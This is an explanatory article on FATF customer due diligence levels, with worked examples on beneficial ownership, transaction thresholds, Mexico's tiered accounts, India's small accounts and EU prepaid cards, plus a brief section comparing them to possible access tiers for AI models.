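# Simplified, standard and enhanced customer due diligence under the FATF standards, and what could trigger similar tiers for AI access

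## What customer due diligence is and who sets the rules

Customer due diligence is the set of checks a bank or other regulated firm must make on a customer before and while serving them. The firm identifies the customer and verifies that the identity is real. It does the same for the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the customer or for whom the customer makes a transaction. It also finds out what the customer wants the account for and monitors the account for as long as the relationship lasts. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, sets the international standard for these checks, and countries turn that standard into law. The standard includes an ordinary level of checks, a lighter one for lower risk and a heavier one for higher risk.

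### Why private firms check their customers

Money laundering means handling the proceeds of crime to hide where they came from. Textbooks usually divide it into three stages. In placement, the money enters the financial system, for example when a drug dealer pays cash into a restaurant's account and books it as takings. In layering, the launderer moves the money through several accounts, companies or countries until the trail is hard to follow. In integration, the money comes back as something that looks lawful, such as rent, a loan or the price of a house. Terrorist financing is the provision or collection of money for terrorist acts, groups or individuals. The money may come from a legal source, such as a salary or a charitable gift, and the sums may be small, so a bank looking for it has to examine where money is going as closely as where it came from.

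Both activities usually need a bank or another firm that stores or moves value. That firm meets the customer first and sees transactions as they happen, while the police tend to get involved months later, if at all. But without a legal duty, the firm has little reason to ask awkward questions. It earns fees from the customer, the victims of the underlying crime are strangers to it, and it may lose business to a competitor that asks nothing. The law therefore puts the same duty on every firm in the sector.

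The checks make it harder to open an account in a false name. They also help the firm know what to expect from the customer. For example, a bank that knows its customer is a village bakery can see that a €400,000 transfer from a shipping company is odd. The checks also leave a record for investigators. When something looks criminal, the firm must send a confidential suspicious transaction report to the national financial intelligence unit.

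Banks are the main case, but the FATF standard also covers "designated non-financial businesses and professions", which include casinos, estate agents, dealers in precious metals, lawyers and accountants. In October 2018 FATF extended its Recommendations to firms that exchange, hold or transfer virtual assets such as bitcoin.

### The FATF and the force of its texts

The G7 countries set up the FATF at their July 1989 summit in response to drug money laundering. FinIntegrity's *FATF Standards* counts 38 jurisdictions and two regional organisations as members today. The 38 include Russia, whose membership the FATF suspended in February 2023. Nine associated regional bodies, such as the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force (CFATF), promote the FATF standards among non-member countries.

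FATF inspects countries and publishes the results, but it cannot legislate or fine a bank, and its Recommendations are not a treaty. In a mutual evaluation, assessors from other countries examine whether a country has the laws that the standard calls for and whether those laws work. Under FATF's assessment methodology, a country must show that its system is effective against the risks it faces, so a law that nobody enforces earns little credit. At its June 2026 plenary meeting, FATF (2026) adopted evaluations of Canada and Türkiye. In the current round, each country also receives a list of key actions with deadlines.

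FATF also publishes two lists of countries with weak systems. The milder one, generally called the grey list, covers "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". The black list covers countries with serious strategic deficiencies, and FATF calls on other countries to take protective action against the risks they pose. Listing can make foreign banks warier of a country's customers, which is much of the reason countries follow FATF's standards even though they are not formally binding.

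The texts differ in weight. The FATF Standards, as FATF (2012) defines them, consist of the Recommendations, their Interpretive Notes and the applicable Glossary definitions. Assessors judge countries against all three. In these assessments, "should", which appears in nearly every sentence of the Recommendations, means "must".

Recommendation 10 sets out four occasions for customer due diligence (a new business relationship, certain occasional transactions, a suspicion of crime, and doubt about the identity data the firm already holds) and the four measures that make up the checks. Its longer Interpretive Note explains how a firm should carry out these measures, including when it must do more and when it may do less.

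The Interpretive Note, however, also lists factors that may point to higher or lower risk, and measures that a firm might add or drop as a result. FATF treats these lists as examples, not as complete lists or mandatory elements of the standard.

The Interpretive Note requires enhanced due diligence where risk is higher, but it lists cash-intensive businesses only as an example of potentially higher risk. A bank therefore does not have to apply enhanced due diligence to every takeaway restaurant that deposits most of its income in cash. It has to consider the cash together with everything else it knows, such as the size of the business, its location and whether the takings fit the number of customers, and it may reasonably conclude that the restaurant is ordinary. A few triggers are fixed rules. The clearest is a customer who holds a prominent public function in a foreign country, for whom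 the bank must always carry out the extra checks.

FATF's guidance and best-practice papers rank below the Standards. They explain the Standards and give examples, but a country does not fail an evaluation for departing from them.

These texts are addressed to countries, not directly to banks. Under Recommendation 10, countries should put the basic duty of customer due diligence into law, but they can impose the details through law or other enforceable means, such as a regulator's binding rules. National law can therefore be stricter than the FATF standards, and it may turn an example in the Interpretive Note into an obligation. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have taken noticeably different approaches.

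### Three levels of checks

The FATF text names only simplified and enhanced measures. "Standard due diligence" is the usual name for what remains when neither applies.

| Level | When it applies | What the firm does | Force under the FATF standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified due diligence | An assessment shows lower risk | Reduces the checks, for example by updating customer details less often | Countries must allow and encourage it; a firm may still do more |
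| Standard due diligence | Neither lower nor higher risk is established | Carries out the ordinary checks on identity, ownership, purpose and transactions | Mandatory |
| Enhanced due diligence | Risk is higher, or a rule demands it | Adds checks, for example on the source of funds (where the money in a transaction or account comes from) | Mandatory; the firm usually chooses the additional checks that fit the risk |

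The levels all follow the risk-based approach, which means that the extent of the checks should be proportionate to the assessed risk. Recommendation 1 applies this approach to the whole system. Countries must identify and assess their risks, firms must do the same for their own business, and both must put more effort where the risk is greater.

Under Recommendation 10, a firm must apply all four measures to its customers, even those who seem harmless. Risk determines only how far each measure goes. Suppose a retired teacher opens a savings account and a trading company with shareholders in three countries opens a business account. The bank must identify and monitor both. An identity document and a sentence about the purpose of the account may be enough for the teacher. For the company, the bank will need to trace the shareholders back to natural persons and understand what the company trades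 and with whom, and it will probably review the account more often.

A country may exempt a particular type of firm or activity from some of the Recommendations if it has assessed the risk as low and can justify the exemption. A bank cannot grant itself an exemption because it finds a customer trustworthy. The "low" risk that can support an exemption is a narrower category than the "lower" risk that supports simplified checks.

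The approach's weakness is that it depends on the quality of the risk assessment. A fixed rule is crude, but everyone can see whether a firm has followed it. A judgement about risk can be wrong in either direction, and firms have more reason to be too strict than too lenient, because a supervisor may punish a firm for checking too little, while a customer turned away for lack of documents seldom has a comparable remedy. FATF's most recent overhaul of Recommendation 1 was largely an attempt to address that imbalance.

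### How the standard developed

FATF adopted its first forty Recommendations in April 1990, less than a year after it was founded (Karataev, 2025, *35 years of 40 Recommendations*). According to the *White paper on crime 2011* by Japan's Ministry of Justice, they already required financial institutions to identify their customers and to report suspicious transactions to the authorities, the two duties at the centre of the present system. The 1990 Recommendations targeted drug trafficking. *FATF*, a short history by Belgium's financial intelligence unit, CTIF-CFI, describes how FATF widened the scope to the proceeds of all serious offences in 1996 and took on terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

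The 2003 revision introduced the structure that firms would recognise today. Earlier texts had mainly covered identifying clients, but FATF now set out customer due diligence as a series of steps that included identifying the beneficial owner, understanding the purpose of the relationship and continuing to scrutinise it. The revision also introduced graded checks, under which firms could adjust the extent of the measures to the risk but had to do more for higher-risk categories, and countries could permit reduced measures where risk was low.

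FATF revised all its recommendations in February 2012. It merged the separate recommendations on terrorist financing into a single list of forty and added measures against the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Customer due diligence moved from Recommendation 5 to Recommendation 10. More importantly, the risk-based approach became Recommendation 1, which made assessing risk a duty in its own right for countries as well as firms. FATF has amended the 2012 text many times, most recently in June 2026.

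FATF made the amendment that matters most for the three levels in February 2025. It had become concerned that its own standard was helping to keep people out of the financial system. When it announced the change, it estimated that about 1.4 billion people had no bank account. FATF was concerned about both fairness and crime. People who cannot open an account use cash or unregulated services, where nobody carries out checks or files reports. CFATF's *Revisions to Recommendation 1* (2025) therefore describes financial exclusion as itself a risk factor for money laundering.

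The best-known change in the amendment is that measures must now be "proportionate" to risk rather than "commensurate" with it. FATF defines a proportionate measure as one that corresponds appropriately to the level of identified risk and effectively mitigates it. The new wording alone probably changed little. CFATF gives "proportionate or commensurate" a single definition, and FATF said it made the change for clarity and consistency with the language of financial-inclusion policy.

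The change to simplified measures is more substantial. Under the earlier wording, countries "may decide to allow" them, so a country could require full checks on every customer and still comply. Since February 2025, countries must "allow and encourage" simplified measures where risk is lower, so that country would no longer comply. Countries must also identify areas of lower risk and give firms guidance on what a simplified approach could look like. Firms must consider varying their measures by the type and level of risk.

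FATF made several smaller changes in the same direction:

- Supervisors must take into account what a firm has already done to reduce its risks. The aim is to avoid overcompliance that results from a partial understanding of those risks.
- Dealing with a customer remotely now counts as an example of potentially higher risk only where the firm has not taken appropriate steps to mitigate it. FATF's reasons were that remote business has become normal in many countries and that digital identity systems may reduce the danger.
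- A country that wants to exempt an activity needs an "assessed" low risk, where the text used to require a "proven" one. It must still justify the exemption.

The second of these is a little odd, because the item was only ever an example. There would have been less need to amend the list if firms and supervisors had always read it that way. More likely, they tend to treat a risk factor in an official list as a rule, whatever its formal status.

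The effect of the duty to encourage is uncertain. CFATF notes that encouragement can be guidance or outreach and that countries need not copy the wording into their laws, so a government could meet the requirement with a circular. Firms remain free to apply the full checks to everyone, and a bank that fears a fine for doing too little may well carry on as before. The requirement on supervisors seems more promising, because a bank is unlikely to use a permission that it expects its supervisor to hold against it later.

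### Why the model comes up for AI

Negligence law requires people to take the care a reasonable person would take to avoid foreseeable harm, and in some cases this extends to the choice of whom to supply. Under the American doctrine of negligent entrustment, someone who hands a car or a gun to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to misuse it may be liable to the victim. A victim could conceivably make a similar argument against an AI company that gave a customer access to a model with dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, if the customer used it to cause harm and a few questions beforehand would have revealed the danger. It is unsettled whether courts would accept this argument and how much inquiry they would expect. Customer due diligence is a developed body of rules on the closely related question of how much a supplier must learn about which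 customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic already run access tiers with identity checks. The comparison with banks is imperfect because a bank can examine the history of a customer's money, while an AI company would mostly have to judge what a customer is going to do. Copying the banks would not settle a lawsuit either, because courts generally treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care but can still find that the whole industry has been careless.

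## Standard due diligence: opening an ordinary company account

Calder Tiles Ltd is a fictional Irish company that imports ceramic tiles from Spain and Portugal and sells them to builders. It has eight employees and turns over about €2 million a year. A holding company, Northmoor Holdings, owns half of its shares. Calder's managing director, Ana Ruiz, wants to open a current account at a bank that has never dealt with the company. The bank has no grounds for treating Calder as lower risk, and having one holding company is too common to make it higher risk, so standard due diligence applies.

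### When a firm has to make the checks

Under Recommendation 10, a bank must carry out customer due diligence whenever it establishes a business relationship, however small the sums. If Calder deposited €50 and left it there for a year, the bank would still have to find out who owns the company. An account stays open for later transactions, and the bank cannot know on the first day how much money will pass through it.

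Most one-off dealings trigger the checks only above a certain value, so firms need to distinguish them from business relationships. EU law defines a business relationship as a commercial or professional relationship, with or without a written contract, that the firm expects to involve some repetition or duration, or that later turns out to. Any other transaction is occasional. AMLA, the EU's new anti-money laundering authority, published draft criteria for the distinction in February 2026. Springlex's *RTS on criteria for business relationships and occasional transactions* (2026), an unofficial copy of the draft, gives a one-off donation through a crowdfunding site as an example of an occasional transaction. A lawyer's work selling one house for a client and buying another in the same property chain is closer to a business relationship, because the client keeps sending instructions and money.

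The draft criteria are most contentious for online services. AMLA wants firms to consider registration for a service with ongoing access as a sign that the customer relationship will last. Suppose someone registers with a payment app, sends €40 to a friend and never opens the app again. If registration makes her a continuing customer, the app has to run the full set of checks on her, because the thresholds apply only to occasional customers. The Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to AMLA consultation on RTS on AMLR Article 19(9)* (2026) makes essentially this objection. GDF, an industry body for digital-asset firms, welcomed the criterion because crypto firms typically complete their checks at registration anyway.

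The European Banking Federation makes a broader request in *EBF feedback on the AMLA Draft Regulatory Technical Standard on business relationships* (2026), asking for criteria that work as risk indicators and not as automatic triggers. AMLA's draft partly does this already, because a firm that finds a criterion met must still check whether the legal definition fits. But the draft also treats online registration as normally implying some duration, so a cautious compliance officer will probably check everyone who registers.

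FATF's general threshold for occasional transactions is USD/EUR 15,000. A customer could stay under it by splitting a payment, so a firm must add together transactions that appear to be linked. Suppose that Ana, before she has the bank account, needs pounds in cash to buy a second-hand tile-cutting machine for Calder at an auction in England. Acting for Calder, she changes €6,000 at a currency exchange office on Monday, €5,500 on Wednesday and €4,500 on Friday. Each exchange is well below the threshold, but the total reaches €16,000 on Friday, so the office has to carry out the checks that day. If Friday's €4,500 were instead Ana's own money for a family holiday, the customer and the purpose would be different, and Calder's total would stay at €11,500.

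FATF does not fix the period over which a firm should look for linked transactions. EU law describes linked transactions as those that have a similar origin, destination and purpose, or share other relevant characteristics, over a specific period. Under the AMLA draft, fees do not count towards a transaction's value. Three linked exchanges of €4,995, each with a €10 fee, would therefore total €14,985, just under FATF's €15,000 threshold, rather than €15,015.

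The office can add up the three exchanges only if it recognises Ana on Friday as Monday's customer, but on Monday it had no duty to identify her. The AMLA draft allows for this by letting firms include identification in their procedures for spotting linked transactions, so an office that takes the rule seriously will probably ask for a name well below the threshold. Adding up also works only within one firm. If Ana went to three unconnected exchange offices, none of them would see more than €6,000.

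Firms that deal in virtual assets have a lower threshold for occasional transactions, USD/EUR 1,000. Someone who buys €300 of bitcoin four times, in what is evidently one purchase, reaches €1,200 and triggers the checks the fourth time. That total is 8% of the general threshold.

Under FATF's Recommendation 16, some money transfers also trigger the checks. If Ana hands €1,200 in cash to a money-transfer shop for the machine's seller in England, the shop must verify her identity, although the sum is far below €15,000. The earlier text in CFATF's *Recommendation 16* let countries set a threshold of up to USD/EUR 1,000 for cross-border transfers, below which lighter requirements applied. It exempted card payments for goods as long as the card number was included with the payment, but it covered card transfers from one person to another. FATF (2025) revised the Recommendation to make clearer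 who is sending and receiving money in cross-border payments above the same amount. Firms have until the end of 2030 to comply, and FATF still publishes the old version next to the new one.

No threshold applies when the firm suspects money laundering or terrorist financing. If an exchange office clerk has grounds to suspect that a €200 exchange involves criminal money, the office should normally identify the customer, even though it would not ask an ordinary tourist for identification.

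The last trigger is doubt about identification data that the firm already holds. A bank may rely on its earlier checks instead of asking for a passport at every transaction. It can no longer do so if, for example, the passport number on file turns out to belong to someone else, or the customer starts to use the account in a way that does not fit the business it described.

### Identifying the company and the person at the counter

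The bank's customer is Calder, a legal person, and not Ana. The bank needs the company's name, its legal form and proof that it exists, such as a certificate of incorporation. It also needs the address of the registered office, the main place of business if different, the names of the senior managers and the rules that govern the company, which are usually in its constitution or articles of association. If those rules require two directors to sign for any loan, the bank should know that before Ana applies for a loan alone.

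The bank identifies Calder from the form Ana fills in and then, as a separate step, verifies her answers by comparing them with documents, data or information from a reliable and independent source. An extract the bank downloads from the companies register is better evidence than a photocopy from Ana, because she could have altered the photocopy.

The bank must also identify Ana, verify her identity and confirm that Calder has authorised her to act, perhaps through a board resolution. Otherwise anyone with a real company's papers, most of which are public, could open an account in that company's name and receive its customers' payments.

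### Tracing the beneficial owners

Only a natural person can be a beneficial owner, so the bank has to identify the people behind Northmoor. Recommendation 10 requires the bank to understand the ownership and control structure and to take reasonable measures to verify the beneficial owners' identities, until it is confident that it knows who they are.

FATF's Interpretive Note sets out a three-step test for companies. The bank first identifies anyone with a controlling ownership interest. If it doubts that they are the real beneficial owners, or if nobody controls the company through ownership, it looks for people who exercise control by other means. If it still finds nobody, it identifies the senior managing official.

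Ana and her former business partner, Ben Okafor, directly own 30% and 20% of Calder. Northmoor owns the remaining 50%. Carla Weiss owns 60% of Northmoor and David Lund owns 40%. The bank works out an indirect share by multiplying the percentages along the chain.

| Person | How they hold the shares | Calculation | Share of Calder | Above 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz | Directly | – | 30% | Yes |
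| Carla Weiss | Through Northmoor | 60% × 50% | 30% | Yes |
| Ben Okafor | Directly | – | 20% | No |
| David Lund | Through Northmoor | 40% × 50% | 20% | No |

With a threshold of 25%, Ana and Carla are beneficial owners. Carla is not on Calder's own list of shareholders, so a bank that checked only that list would have missed her. If someone holds shares by more than one route, the bank adds the percentages. If Ben sold half of his shares to David, David would have 10% directly and 20% through Northmoor, and the total of 30% would make him a beneficial owner as well.

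The 25% figure comes more from national laws than from FATF, which mentions it only as an example and says that a controlling interest depends on the company's ownership structure. The EU's new anti-money laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, counts people with 25% or more as beneficial owners, while the UK's rules count only those with more than 25%. A company with four equal shareholders therefore has four beneficial owners by shareholding under the EU rule and none under the UK rule.

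A bank that looks only at percentages can also overlook the person in charge. Suppose Carla owned 51% of one company, which owned 51% of a second company, which owned 51% of Calder. Her share of Calder would be 51% × 51% × 51%, or about 13.3%, well under the threshold. But her majority at every level would let her decide how the first company votes in the second and how the second votes in Calder, so she could normally choose Calder's directors. The 13.3% measures her economic interest, roughly the part of the profits that would reach her if every company paid them all out, and is a very weak guide to how much control she has.

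Control may not come from shares. Suppose Ben, who has only 20% of Calder, has also lent it €800,000 under a contract that lets him replace the board if the company misses a repayment. A shareholders' agreement that lets one person appoint most of the directors can have a similar effect. Ana might also hold her 30% as a nominee, on the instructions of someone who would rather stay off the register. FATF added definitions of "nominator" and "nominee shareholder or director" to its Glossary in March 2022, when it tightened its rules on company ownership.

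The order of the three steps has a weakness here. Ana and Carla already appear to satisfy the ownership step, and the bank has to look for control by other means only if it doubts that result. A clerk who has filled in two names may see no reason to ask about loans. But the bank also has a wider duty to understand the company's control structure, and I think it should therefore ask every company whether anyone who doesn't appear in the ownership figures can direct it. The question is quick to ask, and doubt rarely arises until somebody asks it.

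The bank records the senior managing official as a fallback, when no natural person controls the company through ownership or other means. If twelve cousins each owned a twelfth of Calder, about 8.3%, and none had special power over the others, the bank would record the managing director. Recording her gives the bank someone to hold responsible for the company's answers, but it does not make her the owner. If Ana refuses to explain who owns or controls Northmoor, the bank has not completed its checks and cannot complete them by recording her name instead.

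The bank may take ownership data from a public register, the customer or another reliable source. For Calder, it might compare a signed ownership chart from Ana with the register entries for both companies, and ask Carla for a copy of her passport. If a listed company that must disclose its owners held the controlling interest in Calder, the bank would not need to trace that company's shareholders. If a family trust held Carla's shares, the bank would have to identify the people connected to the trust, including the person who set it up, the trustees and the beneficiaries.

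### Purpose and monitoring

The bank must also understand what the account is for. With a savings account the purpose is often obvious, and Recommendation 10 requires further information only "as appropriate". For Calder, the bank will want figures. Ana expects about €167,000 a month from builders, nearly all by bank transfer. Most of it will go to four tile manufacturers, the staff, the landlord and the tax authority.

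Recommendation 10 requires the bank to check throughout the relationship that transactions fit what it knows about the customer, its business and its risk, including, where necessary, the source of funds. If Northmoor receives €300,000 in the fourth month from a company that has never bought its tiles, the bank should ask why. Without Ana's original estimate for comparison, the bank might have mistaken the payment for a month of strong sales. If the money is a loan for a new warehouse, the loan agreement will probably be enough to explain it, and the bank can update its file.

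### When verification can come later

The bank should normally verify Calder and its beneficial owners before or while it opens the account. Countries may allow it to finish afterwards, but only if it does so as soon as reasonably practicable, manages the risk effectively in the meantime and needs the delay to avoid interrupting the normal conduct of business. FATF's examples of such a need include securities trading, where a customer may need to buy or sell before the price moves, and business that does not take place face to face. Many customers now open accounts online, so the second example could cover many accounts, and the limits on delay have to come mainly from the other two conditions.

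Suppose the bank has verified Calder and Ana, but Carla is travelling and cannot send a certified copy of her passport for ten days. The bank could open the account under restrictions. FATF requires procedures for using an account before verification, such as limits on the number, type or amount of transactions, and monitoring of large or complex transactions outside the expected pattern. FATF sets no figures, so the bank might accept up to €20,000 from builders and block all outgoing payments until the passport arrives. Blocking outgoing payments is the more useful restriction because the bank can still deal with suspicious money that has not left the account.

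The bank can delay only verification. It must already know that Carla is a beneficial owner and have her details, because otherwise it could not judge the risk of opening the account early. If the passport never arrives, the bank cannot make the temporary limits permanent, and the separate rules on ending a relationship apply.

### Customers the bank already has

FATF requires a bank to apply the measures to existing customers, including those whose files predate the current rules, but the bank does not have to check them all again at once. It must do so at appropriate times, on the basis of materiality and risk, and take into account when it last checked them and whether the information it obtained was adequate.

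If Calder had opened its account in 1998 and its file contained a certificate of incorporation but nothing about Northmoor, the bank would have good reason to review that file before an equally old one for a pensioner with €900 in savings. More money moves through Calder's account, and the bank would not know who controls half the shares. A change can also bring the review forward. If Carla sells her stake in Northmoor, the bank's old information about her may still be accurate but no longer identify Calder's owner.

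### How deep the checks go

The amount of work involved in standard due diligence varies by customer. Paragraph 19 of the Interpretive Note gives three examples of variables that can raise or lower the risk, alone or in combination: the purpose of the account or relationship, the level of assets or size of transactions, and the regularity or duration of the relationship. Elsewhere, the Note has separate lists of factors that indicate lower risk and factors that indicate higher risk.

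Size is the simplest factor. If Calder expected to move €40 million a year with the same eight employees, the bank would want to see contracts or accounts that explained the volume. At €2 million, Ana's description and the latest annual accounts may be enough. Purpose can also affect the checks, even when the amount stays the same. If Calder uses the account to pay tile manufacturers, the bank can compare a regular pattern of payments with invoices. If Calder opens the account to receive €2 million once and send it abroad the next day, the bank has little to compare and hardly any time to ask questions, so it has to do most of its checks before the money arrives.

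The length of the relationship is harder to interpret. After ten years of ordinary payments to the same manufacturers, the bank has evidence about Calder that it could not have collected when the account was opened, and it may reasonably review the file less often. But staff can become less curious about a long-standing customer, and a criminal who buys an old company also acquires its unremarkable account history. The bank should give the ten years less weight if Calder has just been sold.

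## Simplified due diligence: basic accounts and anonymous prepaid cards

Calder's bank applied the ordinary checks because nothing pointed to lower risk. If the customer had been a listed company or a town council, the bank could have considered simplified due diligence, which reduces the checks but keeps all four measures. Mexico used reduced checks to bring people with little paperwork into the banking system. The EU went further for low-value prepaid cards and let issuers sell them without knowing who the buyer was. It lowered the limits on these cards after the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015.

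### When a firm may do less

FATF's Interpretive Note requires the country or the firm to adequately analyse the risk before simplifying checks. A bank that wants to simplify checks on student accounts, for example, should look at how much money these accounts receive, where it comes from and how often criminals have used the accounts to pass on stolen funds. The balances are small, but criminals often recruit students to lend out their accounts, so the bank may well find that the risk is ordinary.

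The Note gives examples of customers, products and countries that may present lower risk. The customers are supervised financial institutions, listed companies that must disclose their owners, and public bodies. A bank can identify them from public sources or rely on the supervision they are already under.

FATF's examples of lower-risk products include life insurance with a yearly premium below USD/EUR 1,000 or a single premium below USD/EUR 2,500. They also include workplace pensions that take contributions from wages and do not let members transfer their rights to anyone else. A launderer gains little from such a pension because he cannot withdraw the money until he retires or sell his claim before then. FATF also lists products that provide defined and limited services to certain types of customers to widen access to finance. Basic bank accounts usually fall into this category.

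A country may count as lower risk if credible sources, such as a mutual evaluation, show that it has effective controls or little corruption. All of these factors are only examples, and they don't guarantee that a customer is low risk. A listed mining company may have transparent owners but still present a serious bribery risk if it wins most of its contracts from one foreign ministry.

A financial institution cannot use simplified checks if it suspects money laundering or terrorist financing, or if a specific higher-risk scenario applies. Suppose a retired fisherman's basic account receives only his pension until, in the third month, eleven strangers send him €90 each and he withdraws the €990 in cash the same afternoon. If the transfers make the bank suspicious, it can no longer rely on simplified checks, even though the sums are small. If a foreign government minister opens the same kind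 of account, that is a higher-risk scenario, and the bank must apply the extra checks for people in prominent public functions, however little she pays in.

### What the firm may reduce

FATF gives four examples of simplified measures. A firm does not have to adopt all of them, and those it chooses should fit the reason the risk is lower.

Under simplified due diligence, a bank can take a customer's name and date of birth, open the account and verify the details later, for instance when transactions pass a set amount. Under standard due diligence, a bank that delays verification has to finish it as soon as reasonably practicable. With a monetary threshold, an account that never reaches it may stay unverified for years. If the bank's system adds up deposits only once a month, a customer could also exceed the threshold many times over before the bank checked their identity.

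Simplified due diligence can also mean updating customer details less often. A bank that normally confirms them every three years might do so every eight years for a pensioner's savings account, because the details are unlikely to change much and a mistake would probably affect only a small amount of money. The bank should still act on new information it receives in the meantime, such as a letter showing that the customer has moved to another country.

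Under simplified due diligence, a bank can monitor transactions less closely, using a reasonable monetary threshold. For example, staff might review only payments above €500 on a basic account and leave the rest to automatic checks. The threshold works less well once customers know it, because those with something to hide can send €490 instead. The bank can partly solve this by also counting payments.

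A bank does not need to ask what an account is for if the type of account makes this obvious, as with one that can receive only a state pension. The bank can infer much less from a general current account, even when the balance is low.

The Interpretive Note also warns that a customer who presents a lower risk for identification does not automatically present a lower risk for monitoring. For example, a bank can confirm in minutes that a public hospital exists and who runs it, but the hospital's purchasing manager might approve €40,000 a month in false invoices from his brother's company. The bank could simplify the identification but should still monitor the payments closely.

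A bank may find it hard to identify a refugee who fled without papers, but it can easily monitor an account that receives only a €400 monthly allowance. If the bank caps deposits and blocks transfers abroad, it can accept weaker proof of identity because the account could be used to do little harm. Tiered accounts are based on this exchange.

Simplified due diligence does not cover anonymous products. Recommendation 10 prohibits anonymous accounts, and even the lightest simplified check depends on the firm knowing who its customer is. A country that wants to allow anonymous products has to rely on the separate exemption for assessed low risk, which is harder to justify.

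### Mexico's account levels

A market trader in Oaxaca may earn a steady income but have no payslip, lease or utility bill in her own name. If every account required the same documents, she would have to find the missing papers or keep using cash. Mexico instead bases the required paperwork on the size of the account.

The Bank of Mexico's *Circular 14/2011* (2011) set four levels for peso deposit accounts. It expressed the limits in UDIs, units whose peso value the central bank adjusts for inflation, and one UDI was worth about 4.6 pesos when the circular appeared. The finance ministry set the matching identification rules. In outline, the levels began as follows:

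| Level | Limit on monthly deposits | In pesos, mid-2011 | What the bank asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 UDIs, and a balance of no more than 1,000 UDIs | About 3,400 | No identification |
| 2 | 3,000 UDIs | About 13,700 | Basic details such as name, date of birth and address, without copies of documents |
| 3 | 10,000 UDIs | About 45,700 | Full customer details, without copies of documents |
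| 4 | None | – | Full customer details and copies of documents |

Level 1 accounts need both a deposit cap and a balance cap. With only a balance cap, a customer could deposit 1,000 UDIs every morning, spend them by evening and move about 30,000 UDIs in a month. The deposit cap prevents this, and the balance cap stops customers from saving up a large anonymous sum over the year. Only individuals can hold a Level 1 account, and they can spend from it by card but not by mobile phone.

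The trader might start at Level 2. If she deposited 9,000 pesos a month in 2011, she would stay well inside the limit, and the bank would not need a copy of her electricity bill. If she began to supply an office canteen and her deposits rose to 20,000 pesos a month, the account could no longer take all her income, so she would have to move to Level 3 and give the bank the rest of her details. Because of the limit, customers face further checks at about the time their business grows large enough to justify them, and most of those who never outgrow Level 2 avoid them.

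According to CGAP, a research partnership on financial inclusion based at the World Bank, the lower levels were cheap to run because banks could open accounts without meeting the customer, keep records without paper and have other firms carry out the identity checks. Low costs matter because a bank earns very little on an account that holds a few hundred pesos. If opening the account takes a clerk forty minutes, the bank has a good commercial reason to turn the customer away, even when the law allows the account.

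Level 2's limit of 3,000 UDIs adjusts for inflation and was worth more than 25,000 pesos by 2026. A fixed limit of 13,700 pesos would have become steadily stricter as prices rose, without anyone deciding that the risk had increased.

The Bank of Mexico widened the levels again in June 2026. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Mexico’s Central Bank Introduces Simplified Account Rules to Accelerate Digital Payments Adoption*, the bank created a "Level 3 Bis" account for small and medium-sized businesses, which it hopes will bring about four million small merchants into digital payments. The account can take cash deposits of up to 3,000 UDIs and much larger amounts by electronic transfer. The higher limit for transfers makes sense because, unlike cash, they come with a record of the sender's account. The Mexican bankers' association, ABM (2026), welcomed the changes as a way to reduce the use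 of cash and bring more businesses into the formal economy. Its members also stand to gain the merchants as customers, so its approval is weak evidence about the risk.

### Uptake and abuse

Banks and customers took up the Mexican tiers. Banamex, one of the country's largest banks, and the convenience-store chain OXXO created a debit card linked to a Level 2 account, which shop staff could sell at the till. Customers opened several million of these accounts within a few years.

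Growth in the national totals does not show how many people entered the banking system through simplified checks, because the totals include traditional accounts and one person can have several. BBVA Research (2024) counted 72.6 million savings and transaction accounts in pesos in mid-2024, 37.1% more than six years earlier. Payroll accounts grew by only 18.1% over the same period, so people seem to have opened more accounts on their own initiative and not only because an employer wanted somewhere to pay their wages.

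Evidence on abuse is even weaker, because statistics on fraud and money laundering seldom separate accounts by how thoroughly customers were checked. An unplanned test in India provides more direct evidence.

India introduced "small accounts" in 2010 for people without official identity documents. A customer could open one with a photograph and a signature or thumbprint made in front of a bank officer. The account could receive up to 100,000 rupees a year and hold up to 50,000 at any time, and withdrawals and transfers together were limited to 10,000 a month. It lasted twelve months, and the bank could extend it for another twelve if the customer showed that she had applied for an identity document. India treated the light checks as a temporary step toward full identification, whereas Mexico lets customers remain at its lower account levels. The time limit reduces the number of poorly identified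 accounts, but it can also exclude people whose applications the government is slow to process.

In 2014 the Indian government began a national drive to open basic accounts, some with these reduced checks and many with full identification. Two years later it abruptly withdrew the two highest-value banknotes, which made up about 86% of the currency in circulation by value. Anyone with undeclared cash had to deposit it in a bank within weeks. Deposits in the basic accounts rose from about 456 billion rupees to more than 700 billion in about a month. The authorities feared that wealthier people were paying poor account holders to deposit cash for them, and the central bank temporarily limited withdrawals from the accounts.

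Much of the increase was probably innocent, since poor households also had old notes to deposit. But the episode shows that a large stock of basic accounts can attract outsiders' money very quickly. Better identification would have solved only part of the problem, because many of the account holders had passed full identity checks and the bank still did not know whose cash they were depositing.

### Prepaid cards in the EU

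With a prepaid card, the customer pays first and spends the stored value later. Some cards work only in one shop or chain. A general-purpose card runs on a network such as Visa or Mastercard, so the holder can use it at millions of merchants, much like a debit card but without a linked bank account. EU law treats the stored value as electronic money.

The EU's 2015 anti-money laundering directive let member states waive three of the four due diligence measures for low-risk electronic money: identifying and verifying the customer, doing the same for the beneficial owner, and establishing the purpose of the relationship. The fourth measure, monitoring, stayed in place. A member state needed a risk assessment that showed low risk, and the card had to meet all of these conditions:

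- It stored no more than €250. A member state could raise this to €500 for cards that worked only on its own territory.
- It was not reloadable, or it had a monthly payment limit of €250 and worked only in that member state.
- The holder could use it only to buy goods or services.
- Nobody could load it with anonymous electronic money.
- The issuer monitored transactions well enough to detect unusual or suspicious ones.

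The exemption did not cover a cash withdrawal or refund of more than €100. Suppose a woman bought a €200 prepaid card for her nephew. The issuer did not need her name or his, but it had to apply the ordinary checks before he could withdraw €150 in cash.

Without the ban on loading a card with anonymous electronic money, someone could buy ten anonymous cards for €250 each and transfer their value to an eleventh, leaving that card's monthly spending limit as the only restriction.

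On 13 November 2015, terrorists killed 130 people in Paris. Ten days later, France's finance minister, Michel Sapin, said the attackers had used prepaid cards in their preparations, and officials mentioned payments for accommodation in particular. The European Commission cited the attacks when it proposed stricter limits on prepaid cards in July 2016.

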